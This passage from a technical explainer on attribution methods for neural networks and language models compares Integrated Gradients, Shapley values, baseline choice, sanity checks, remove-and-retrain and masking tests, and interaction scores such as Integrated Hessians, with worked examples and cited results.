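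The derivation requires a sufficiently smooth function. A ReLU network has kinks where no gradient exists, and a path that runs along a kink can invalidate the derivation. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the original completeness claim of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan was therefore false in general. Completeness holds if the function has a limited slope and a gradient at almost every point of the path.

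For the two-word classifiers, let the baseline be a review with neither word. At the point α, both a and b equal α. The scores for the first word are

OR: ∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = ½

AND: ∫₀¹ α dα = ½

The second word gets the same score in each case. Integrated Gradients therefore avoids the zero gradients that made "superb" and "wonderful" look irrelevant under OR. But it gives "not" and "bad" those same scores under AND, so we can no longer tell from the scores whether the output needs both words or only one. We could tell from the plain gradients, which were 0 under OR and 1 under AND.

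Averaging can also cancel misleading local slopes. When we added 5a(1 − a) to the OR formula, the first word's gradient fell from 0 to −5. The extra slope averages to zero as a goes from 0 to 1, so the word's Integrated Gradients score remains ½.

However, the scores still depend on inputs that no text could produce. If a and b are each 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent, the functions ab and a²b have the same output for every text. Yet Integrated Gradients gives the two words ½ each for ab, and ⅔ and ⅓ for a²b.

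Shapley values avoid this dependence. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings between its members. We add the words in every possible order, record how much the output changes when we add each one, and average the results. Each word gets ½ under both AND and OR, because the output changes only when we add the second word under AND and the first under OR, and each word holds that position in half of the orders. The values for a²b are also ½ and ½, because the calculation uses only inputs in which each word is either present or absent. A set of n words has 2ⁿ combinations, so a widely used method called SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample.

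### What a baseline prompt could be

Integrated Gradients explains how the model's output for the prompt differs from its output for another input, so the scores depend on which input we choose for comparison. The table shows how much this choice matters for the two-word classifiers when both words are in the review. Each cell gives the first word's score, then the second's.

| Baseline review | OR | AND |
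|---|---|---|
| Neither word | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Second word only | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| First word only | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

When the baseline differs from the input in only one word, completeness means that word's score equals the whole change in output, which is the effect of adding the word. The score therefore again distinguishes OR from AND.

The usual "empty" baselines all have problems for a language model. A prompt of zero vectors isn't text, and the model may never have processed anything like it in training. Padding or placeholder tokens are in the vocabulary, but a long row of them is an unusual prompt that produces its own next-token probabilities. If the baseline gives "the" the same log-probability as the real prompt does, the prompt words' scores for the output "the" must sum to zero, even if individual words matter a great deal.

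The comparison is easier to interpret when the baseline is another real prompt. Suppose we explain the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" for "The capital of France is". If the baseline is "The capital of Italy is", "France" gets the entire difference and "capital" gets zero. If the baseline is "The president of France is", "capital" gets the entire difference and "France" gets zero. A word that is the same in both prompts scores zero even if the output depends on it.

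This approach requires both prompts to have the same number of tokens, with matching words in the same positions. If several words differ, the scores still add up to the real difference between the two outputs, but how that difference is divided among the words depends on embeddings along the path that mix the two prompts. We could also average over many baseline prompts, which makes the scores depend less on any one baseline but harder to describe.

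Arras and colleagues left Integrated Gradients out of their comparison partly because it requires choosing a baseline. In ordinary use, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, so the analyst has no standard for making that choice. When the analyst wants to compare two particular inputs, such as France and Italy, that comparison determines the baseline.

### The argument from axioms

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the best-known kind of defence of Integrated Gradients. Apollo wanted to measure how strongly a value in one layer of a network affects a value in the next. It starts from four requirements:

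- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same outputs for all inputs get the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the output, measured from the baseline.
- Sensitivity: an input gets a score of zero if the output doesn't depend on it mathematically.
- Linearity: if an output is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The post cites a 2004 economics result by Friedman that only path methods meet all four requirements. A path method integrates the gradient along a route from the baseline to the input, or averages over several routes. Many routes are possible, so Apollo adds a fifth requirement about coordinates. If we rotate the axes so that one points along the layer's vector, that axis should get all the credit, since the vector has no component along the others. Any route that bends away from the straight line moves along some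 other axis, and we can choose a function that gives that axis a non-zero score. Therefore only Integrated Gradients, which uses the straight line, meets the fifth requirement.

This argument works well for hidden layers, where the choice of axes is largely arbitrary, but it is less convincing for prompts, which already come divided into tokens. We may not care which axes describe a token's embedding, but a rotation that mixes "France" with "capital" has no obvious meaning. If we allow only rotations within each token, other routes also qualify. For example, we could move the first token straight from its baseline to its real embedding, then the second, and so on. Averaging the scores over all token orders gives Shapley values with tokens as the members of the group.

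Implementation invariance also applies only to models that agree on all embeddings, not just those of real tokens. Two models that give the same output for every prompt can therefore get different scores, as ab and a²b do.

Some readers of the post rejected completeness, and one argued that no sensible method could achieve it and that we don't need it. Apollo replied that scores without any such constraint hardly seem to be attributions, but said it wasn't particularly confident. Apollo also had no principled way to choose a baseline. Another objection was that a single removal takes less compute than Integrated Gradients. Apollo answered that measuring every connection between two layers of d features takes about d² runs by removal, but only a number of backward passes proportional to d by Integrated Gradients.

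Anyone who accepts all five axioms must use this formula once they have a baseline. But the axioms don't guarantee that its scores answer a practical question, such as what would happen if a feature increased slightly.

### Why a complete score can't reveal local behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they may not. Suppose an analyst wants to use a feature's score to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it". Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision among models that fit the first description, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Their Theorem 3.3 states that, for any complete and linear method and any decision rule based on its scores,

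specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet this definition.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave as described near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

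The proof relies on the freedom to change the model far from the input. With one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(x̃). Let the input be 1, the baseline be 0 and the neighbourhood run from 0.9 to 1.1. Two models could be:

| Model | Near the input | At the baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | f(x) = x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Falling | f(x) = 2 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For both models, a straight line connects the baseline value to the edge of the neighbourhood. Both output 1 at the input, so both scores are 0.5. However, a small increase in x raises one model's output and lowers the other's. The general proof shows that any local behaviour can occur with any score. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

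The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that the scores mislead for every model. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case, using the functions axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1 and for a range of baselines, the score from any complete and linear method had the opposite sign to the slope more than a quarter of the time.

Integrated Gradients measures how much each feature contributes to the output's difference from a baseline, not the local slope, so the score of 0.5 in the example is correct for both models. The theorem shows that a model's sensitivity to a feature cannot be inferred from the feature's contribution, and the earlier examples showed that the reverse inference fails too. The theorem doesn't directly cover the relevance methods for transformers, which divide up the output itself instead of its difference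 from a baseline.

### Tests on trained networks

The experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, described earlier for gradients, suggest that the problem extends beyond specially constructed functions. In the same tests of small changes to one feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

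The baseline affected the results here too. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros, which was the average of the rescaled tabular data, than with a baseline that set each feature to its minimum value. An analyst could not have known before the test which baseline to prefer.

The tests were about local changes, which favours local methods, and the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature. A single pixel usually has very little effect on a classifier, so the image results may be weak evidence about larger regions. The tests are still relevant to practice, because people often read a positive score as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output.

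### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also work out how reliable their alternative is, which is to run the model many times on altered inputs. To find out whether p features matter within a range δ, their test changes all of them by random amounts n times and reports an effect if the output ever rises above its starting value. It never raises a false alarm when the features have no effect. If the model's slope is at most L and the features can raise the output by at least ε, they give the probability of detecting this as

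1 − [1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ]ⁿ

In their ten-feature example, L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01. For a detection rate of 90%, the formula gives about 22,000 runs, close to the roughly 20,000 mentioned earlier.

The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when the effect is greatest at the edge of the range, which is common because larger changes often have larger effects. The region where the test can detect the effect is then only half as wide for each feature, so the factor of 2 disappears. With ten features, a random search could need about 22 million runs. Under the same assumptions, a grid with three evenly spaced values per feature is certain to find the effect in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, runs, because the gaps between values are too small to miss it.

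Deleting words from a prompt is a simpler problem, because each word is either present or absent. If the analyst divides a prompt into ten phrases, there are 1,024 combinations to run. From the results, the analyst can calculate the effect of removing any combination of phrases, identify which phrases are sufficient alone, and compute exact Shapley values for that way of deleting text. Each extra phrase doubles the number of runs, so 20 phrases would need more than a million.

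## Tests of whether gradient scores match model behaviour

If the definition of a gradient doesn't make its scores valid measures of importance, we have to compare the scores with something the model does. The choice of comparison can determine which score does better. In the "Dogs often" example, gradient × input ranked the words by the effect of zeroing their embeddings, and the gradient norm ranked them by the effect of changing their embeddings very slightly. Each ranking was accurate for the change it measured but wrong for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues tested small changes to one feature, but most researchers have deleted features instead, which favours scores that measure the effect of removal.

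### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the minimal requirement that an explanation of a trained network should change when the network's weights change. An edge detector fails this requirement because it outlines the objects in a picture without using a network, but its outlines looked very similar to some published heat maps.

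The main test replaces the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compares the heat map with the original after each step. A second test trains a new network on shuffled labels, which it can memorise, but it does no better than chance on new pictures. If a method produces the same heat maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't be explaining how pictures relate to their labels.

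Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random.

Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Their signed scores lost all correlation with the original scores almost as soon as the top layers became random. The absolute values stayed correlated, however, and a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights. The image remains visible because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels equal zero, so they score zero whatever the gradient, and even random gradients trace the digit. Something similar could happen with a prompt if some tokens' embeddings have much larger norms than others.

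*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that does not modify gradients during the backward pass responded to random weights. It also warned that the results depend on how the analyst draws the random weights.

Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness. Both scores in the "Dogs often" example rank the words differently, yet both pass because they depend on the coefficients. The misleading gradients of Wang and colleagues' merged classifiers would presumably pass too, because they came from the facade's weights.

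Failing the test may not be conclusive either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, contains nothing but the digit. A random network may respond to the digit's shape, and a trained network should, so their maps can look alike even if the method depends on the model. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both the trained network and the pictures used in the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over several tasks t:

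Λ(x) = Σₜ P(t | x) [H(x; Mₜ) − H(x; M′)]

Here H is the heat map for picture x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. In one task, the network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. For an ordinary digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's.

So Guided Backpropagation can depend on the model. But its maps barely changed when researchers randomized the weights of ordinary image classifiers, which is still a reason to avoid using it to find faults in them. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test, but conclude that the test may be too weak for choosing between methods.

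### Planting a known answer

A stronger test is possible when the designer of a task knows which part of the input determines the label. Yona and Greenfeld built such tasks by adding a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each picture of a digit. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition, each with 99% accuracy. In their example maps, plain gradients highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. They also combined two small photographs in one picture and let only one determine the label, and the trained network's gradient map highlighted that one. These results favour gradients, but Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from a few examples.

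Researchers can also test importance scores by planting a clue in a dataset. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) describes an example from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2022). Bastings, Ebert and colleagues introduced spurious correlations into real datasets and checked whether importance scores detected them. For instance, an analyst might insert an invented word into positive reviews only. If a model learns this shortcut, the invented word should receive a high importance score. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues concluded that a method's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. Madsen and colleagues point out that a method that passes with a planted clue therefore may not be faithful for another model and dataset.

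The analyst also has to confirm that the model uses the clue, for example by adding the invented word to negative reviews and checking whether the predictions change. Even if the model does use the word, an accurate gradient can fail to show it. If the word appears twice in a review and one copy is enough for the prediction, both copies can have a gradient of zero, as with the OR classifier.

### Deleting features and retraining the model

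Deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring features, use ordinary data. The usual objection is that the altered inputs are unlike anything the model saw in training, so accuracy may fall because the inputs are strange rather than because the deleted features were useful.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that correctly identified 76.68% of the pictures in the ImageNet dataset. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, but the original network couldn't use it.

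Their solution is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average value for each colour channel.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures, five for each setting.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random deletion.

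Deleting the features that a good score ranks highest should lower accuracy more than deleting features at random. On all three datasets and at every level of deletion, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy less than random deletion did. They did no better than an edge filter. Averaging the squares of the gradients from 15 noisy copies of a picture, or taking the variance of those gradients, did far better than random deletion.

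Squaring the scores without adding noise made the three basic methods perform slightly better than random. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so the original rankings probably used signed scores, which put a pixel with a large negative gradient near the bottom. Using signed scores may partly explain the poor result for plain gradients.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. To justify retraining, Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 features, of which only four depended on the label. They deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that a test without retraining can make a bad ranking look good.

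Their formula for the data allows another interpretation. All 16 features share a source of random noise, so a model can use the uninformative features to cancel the noise in the informative ones. A version with three features shows the effect:

x₁ = z + η,  x₂ = η,  x₃ = η

Suppose x₁ = z + η and x₂ = x₃ = η, where the label depends on z and η is noise. The model x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ recovers z exactly. Setting x₂ to 0 changes its output to z + ½η, so the model relies on x₂, even though x₂ alone contains no information about the label. A model retrained without x₂ can still recover z exactly by computing x₁ − x₃. The test without retraining measures how much the original model relies on a feature, while ROAR measures whether a retrained model can be as accurate without it. A gradient could therefore describe the original model perfectly and still do badly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge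 that they evaluate a different model, but argue that when accuracy does fall, the deleted features were very likely informative to the original model.

A second problem, noted in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, is that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. If a heat map picks out a bird exactly, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. The retrained network can learn to recognise the hole, which makes an accurate heat map look worse than it is.

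The shape of the deleted area also affects ROAR results. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed heat maps in ways that used neither the model nor the data. The data processing inequality implies that such processing can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR results. They attribute this to a bias in ROAR towards blurry maps, which they found on three image datasets.

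A likely reason is that a network can predict an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the contents of a large missing patch. This may also partly explain why the two noise-based methods did well. Hooker and colleagues observed that these methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

### Training a model to accept missing words

Madsen and colleagues avoided retraining by preparing the model in advance for deleted tokens. They used RoBERTa, a language model that already has a mask token for hidden words, and trained it further on 16 text classification datasets. They left half of each training batch unchanged and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. This did not reduce accuracy on unmasked text.

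They also checked that the model could handle masked text. When they masked every token, models with ordinary training did worse than always guessing the most common label, while models prepared for masking matched that baseline. In a statistical test, partly masked texts did not appear to be unusual inputs for the prepared models.

One test of a score masks the highest-ranked tokens, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats this until every token is masked. It then compares the fall in accuracy with the fall under random masking. A result of 0 means the score did no better than random masking, and 100 means accuracy fell at once to its level with everything masked. Signed scores can produce results above 100, because masking only the words that support the correct label can push the model towards the wrong one.

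The table gives results for RoBERTa-base on film reviews (SST2) and on synthetic questions (bAbI-2).

| Score | Film reviews | Synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −12.2 | 65.7 |
| Gradient × input, absolute | 23.5 | 92.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 105.6 | 136.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 98.3 |
| Masking one token, signed | 171.3 | 136.0 |
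| Masking one token, absolute | 54.9 | 96.3 |
| Search for the best masking order | 187.3 | 139.2 |

The gradients here are with respect to a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, so the gradient norm differs from the embedding version, but gradient × input is the same dot product as before.

The two best scoring methods for film reviews have an advantage built into the test. Masking one token at a time measures almost exactly what the test measures at its first step, and the search selects whichever order gives the best test result. Treating their success as evidence about importance in general is therefore circular. A gradient norm can measure sensitivity correctly without matching them. Comparing unsigned scores with each other is also fairer, and the gap between those is much smaller. The gradient norm scored 40.4 on film reviews against 54.9 for masking, and the two tied on synthetic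 questions.

Circularity doesn't explain why the signed version of gradient × input did worse than random masking on film reviews, because this score is supposed to estimate the effect of removing a token. One possible cause is that it estimates the effect of setting an embedding to zeros, while the test replaces the token with a mask. Another is curvature. Either way, the result is good evidence against using this score as a substitute for masking in that model.

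These findings apply to the models prepared for masking. Madsen and colleagues couldn't make the same comparison for ordinarily trained versions, because masked text would be unfamiliar to those models and make the test invalid. RoBERTa also classifies text rather than writing replies, and Madsen and colleagues expect that a generative model would be harder to prepare in this way.

### How much text a test keeps

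Another flaw in tests on current language models concerns the size of the scores. Zhao and Shan (2024) proposed two tests that use each token's score, between 0 and 1, as a probability. If a token scores 0.8, the sufficiency test keeps its embedding with probability 0.8 and otherwise replaces it with zeros. The comprehensiveness test removes the embedding with probability 0.8. The two tests roughly measure the sufficiency and necessity of groups of words.

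Both tests measure how far the next-token probabilities move from p to p′, using the Hellinger distance:

H(p, p′) = √(½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)²)

Let H₀ be the distance when every embedding is zero. The results are then

sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

comprehensiveness = H_delete / H₀

Huang and Chan point out that the expected number of tokens kept in the sufficiency test is the sum of the scores. If a prompt has 100 tokens with an average score of 0.2, the test keeps about 20 of them. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but the test then keeps about 40 tokens, which will usually preserve the output better. In the comprehensiveness test, doubling the scores deletes more tokens.

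They measured this effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Grad-ELLM is their own method.

| Method | Expected tokens kept | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |

Random scores beat every established method because they kept about four times as much text. They had no such advantage in the comprehensiveness test, where random scores and Integrated Gradients both got 0.005.

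To correct the problem, Huang and Chan raise each score to a power α, chosen so that the average becomes a fixed target π. Every method then keeps the same expected amount of text. With α = 2, for example, scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, which lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.31 and keeps the order the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under the curve. The shape of the scores still affects the results. A score of exactly zero stays at zero for any positive α, so two methods with the same ranking can have different results.

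Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention. In each chosen layer, it takes the gradient w of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output at the last position. Token i has a value vector vᵢ, which attention would add to that output, and a match score λᵢ between 0 and 1. Its importance in that layer is

max(0, λᵢ w · vᵢ)

If w is (2, −1), vᵢ is (1, 0.5) and λᵢ is 0.8, the token's score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The match scores replace the usual attention weights, which tend to concentrate on a few tokens. The method then combines the scores from several layers.

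Huang and Chan applied the corrected tests to two sentiment datasets, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, and two text-generation datasets. These are the averages for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

| Method | Corrected sufficiency | Corrected comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
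| Gradient × input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |

With the correction, all three gradient scores clearly beat random on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, plain gradients were only slightly better than random, and the other two were worse. The gradients therefore helped find words that preserve the output, but were poor at finding words whose removal would change it most.

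Grad-ELLM also had the best average comprehensiveness on two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but neither lead is robust. On one model it scored 0.520, against 0.517 for DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a reference input back through the network. On the other it led by 0.919 to 0.887, but only because of BoolQ. Over the other four datasets, both methods average about 0.55, slightly less than attention weights. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers in Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures as in the final comparison, which could easily account for the lead of 0.003.

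Other tests gave different rankings. Huang and Chan deleted tokens in order of importance, 5% at a time, and measured how often the predicted label changed. They also ran an insertion test, adding the most important tokens first. In both tests, every gradient method beat a random ranking on average for both smaller models. For Mistral, attention weights did best in the deletion test and plain gradients did best in the insertion test. When Huang and Chan held attention fixed during the corrected sufficiency test, plain gradients and gradient × input outperformed both attention weights and Grad-ELLM. Fixing attention removes one source of curvature, which may have helped the gradient scores.

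The objection about unfamiliar inputs still applies, because Huang and Chan acknowledge that prompts with some embeddings set to zeros may differ from natural text. In the corrected tests, most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need more context to do the task or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

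### Replacing words with likely alternatives

Unfamiliar inputs, such as a prompt with words removed, can give misleading evidence about which words mattered in the original prompt. But if a user plans to shorten the prompt, the model's output on the shortened version is the right evidence, however odd the text looks.

The score in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids damaged text by averaging over the tokens that could plausibly have stood in the same place. For a prompt p, a response r and the token in position t, the score is

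Aₜ = log [P(r | p) / Σᵥ P(r | p with v in position t) B(v)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and B(v) is the probability of v given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only from left to right, so the paper uses Bayes' rule to include the words that come after position t:

B(v) ∝ P(v | earlier words) × P(later words | earlier words, v)

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", the response is "Paris", and the only words that fit in the place of "France" are "France" and "Italy". The probability of "Paris" is 0.9 with "France" and 0.01 with "Italy". If B is 0.3 for "France" and 0.7 for "Italy", the sum is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.277, and the score for "France" is log(0.9/0.277), or about 1.18.

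If an earlier sentence makes "France" almost certain, with B = 0.99, the score falls to about 0.01, even though replacing "France" with "Italy" would still make "Paris" very unlikely. In general, the score can't exceed −log B for the actual token, because that token's own term is part of the sum. A low score can therefore mean that the rest of the prompt already implied the word, even if changing the word would change the response. The score measures importance in another sense, close to how much new information a word adds about the response.

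Researchers can also use the score to choose changes to a prompt. One prompt labelled its two parts "Passage" and "Question" and asked when NASA launched the Cassini probe. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a garbled response that contained the correct year, 1997. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, meaning the response was less likely with this token than with the average plausible alternative. The model favoured an ending that would make the word something like "Sentence". When the researchers replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer. This is useful evidence because they tested a change chosen using the score.

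The main drawback is the amount of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt needs about a million runs of the model. The paper suggests limiting the sum to the most probable replacements.

The paper compares the score with five others on six models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, and seven prompts. Two of the five use gradients: gradient × input and a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values. The other three change the prompt: LIME, masking tokens one at a time, and ReAGent, which substitutes plausible words. In most cases, the new score did better than the others or came close. The paper draws no general conclusion about whether the gradient methods or the other three did better, and seven prompts would be too few to support one.

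One of its four tests, called infidelity, again shows that the choice of test can favour a method. The analyst changes the input at random, uses the scores to predict how the output will change, and calculates the average squared error. The test favours the gradient when the changes to the embeddings are very small, but not when whole words are replaced.

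## Words that matter jointly

In "this movie was not bad", "not" and "bad" make the sentence positive only together. In a prompt that states twice that a meeting is on Tuesday, either statement is enough for the model to answer "Tuesday". A heat map has one number per word, so it can't show either relationship. We need scores for pairs and larger groups of words to show them.

### Measuring an interaction

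Keep the rest of the prompt fixed and run the model four times: with both words, with only the first, with only the second and with neither. The interaction of the two words is

I = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

This is the effect of adding the first word when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. If I is zero, the effect of adding both words is the sum of their separate effects.

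| Classifier | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| XOR (exactly one word) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Negation behaves much like AND. Suppose a classifier's probability of "positive" is 0.9 for "this movie was not bad", 0.02 without "not", 0.4 without "bad" and 0.5 without either. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.98. A fact stated twice behaves like OR. If the probability of "Tuesday" is 0.98 with both statements, 0.96 with only one and 0.10 with neither, the interaction is −0.84. Deleting one statement lowers the probability by only 0.02, but deleting both lowers it by 0.88.

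*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls an interaction synergistic when the features together have more influence than the sum of their separate influences, and redundant when they have less. The interaction's sign alone doesn't distinguish the two. If two words each lower the output, but adding the second to the first lowers it only a little further, the words are redundant even though their interaction is positive.

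The interaction between two words also depends on which output is measured. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are −3 + 4a + 4b, where a and b are 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is absent. The words don't interact in the log-odds. But the probabilities are about 0.05 with neither word, 0.73 with one and 0.99 with both, so the interaction in the probability is −0.42.

### What second derivatives add

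The calculus version of an interaction is the cross-derivative we met earlier, ∂²f/∂a∂b. It is 1 for AND and −1 for OR, so it distinguishes the two classifiers even though their Integrated Gradients scores are the same.

It also corrects the estimate for removing both words. Neither formula contains a squared term, so the second-order expansion around the full prompt is exact:

f(0, 0) = f(1, 1) − ∂f/∂a − ∂f/∂b + ∂²f/∂a∂b

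AND: 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0

OR: 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

The removal effect of the pair is therefore 1 in each case. The gradients alone would have predicted 2 for AND and 0 for OR.

In a real network, second derivatives have the same weakness as first derivatives, because they describe the function only near one point. The function a²b has the same output as AND for every text, but its mixed derivative at (1, 1) is 2. Its second-order expansion there, including the squared term, predicts an output of 1 with both words removed, when the real output is 0. Saturation is also a problem, because the second derivatives, like the first, are all zero if the output has levelled off in every direction around the full prompt.

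### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, deal with saturation by averaging second derivatives along a path from a baseline. The table of all second derivatives is called the Hessian, so their method is Integrated Hessians. It applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first application gives a score for feature i. That score is itself a function of the input, so the second application can divide it among all the features. For two different features, the result is

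Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x̃ + αβ(x − x̃)) dα dβ

What remains of feature i's score after subtracting its interactions with the other features is its main effect, Γᵢᵢ. All the values together add up to f(x) − f(x̃), so the method is complete. For the two-word classifiers with both words present and an empty baseline, the formula gives:

| | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
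| Main effect of each word | ¼ | ¾ | ½ |
| Interaction, Γ₁₂ + Γ₂₁ | ½ | −½ | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The signs are right, but the sizes are half those of the four-run definition. Under AND, neither word has any effect alone, yet the two main effects together account for half of the output. A main effect therefore doesn't measure what a word would do without the others.

Janizek and colleagues use XOR to show that a single score per feature can hide an interaction. Integrated Gradients gives both features zero when both are absent and when both are present, although two positive effects cancel when both are present. Integrated Hessians detects this negative interaction. A Hessian taken only at the input would miss it in their trained network because the output was flat around all four inputs.

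Networks built from ReLU functions consist of linear pieces, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), which approaches ReLU as β grows. This requires no retraining, and a smoother curve also reduces the number of path points needed for an accurate average. Many current language models already use smooth activation functions, so they don't need this replacement.

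The interaction between two tokens in a prompt is the sum of the interactions between all pairs of their embedding coordinates. A program can compute it by backpropagating through the gradient calculation, which takes one extra backward pass per token at each point on the path. A prompt of 100 tokens with 50 points would need about 5,000 of these passes. For methods that measure every pair by running the model, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of features. In timing tests on a small network, Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives with few features but faster with many. With 500 features and 1,000 inputs, an approximate Shapley method would have needed an estimated 1,000 hours.

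Janizek and colleagues tested accuracy on simulated data, where the label was a sum of 20 interactions among ten independent features. They used a version of the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) that removes interactions instead of features. Integrated Hessians found the strongest interactions faster than three of the four other methods. The main text also puts it ahead of the fourth, the approximate Shapley method, but a caption makes an exception for that method.

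Janizek and colleagues' evidence from text consists of examples. DistilBERT, a small language model that they had trained further on film reviews, classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network classified the same sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence and showed mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". When a sentence contained several negative adjectives, each interacted negatively with "movie" but positively with the other adjectives. The positive interactions reflect redundancy, since one negative adjective is enough to make the sentence negative. The examples are plausible, but the researchers didn't check the interactions by deleting the words.

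*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) also measures how one feature affects another's score, using AttnLRP scores for Gemma 3. In a prompt about classifying radiology reports, "pulmonary" mattered more when "embolism" was present, but "embolism" would have mattered more without "pulmonary". An interaction score that is the same in both directions can't show this difference. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second-order information to score tokens in models that generate text from left to right, on the grounds that interactions between tokens make ordinary gradient scores less reliable.

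### Shapley-type interaction scores

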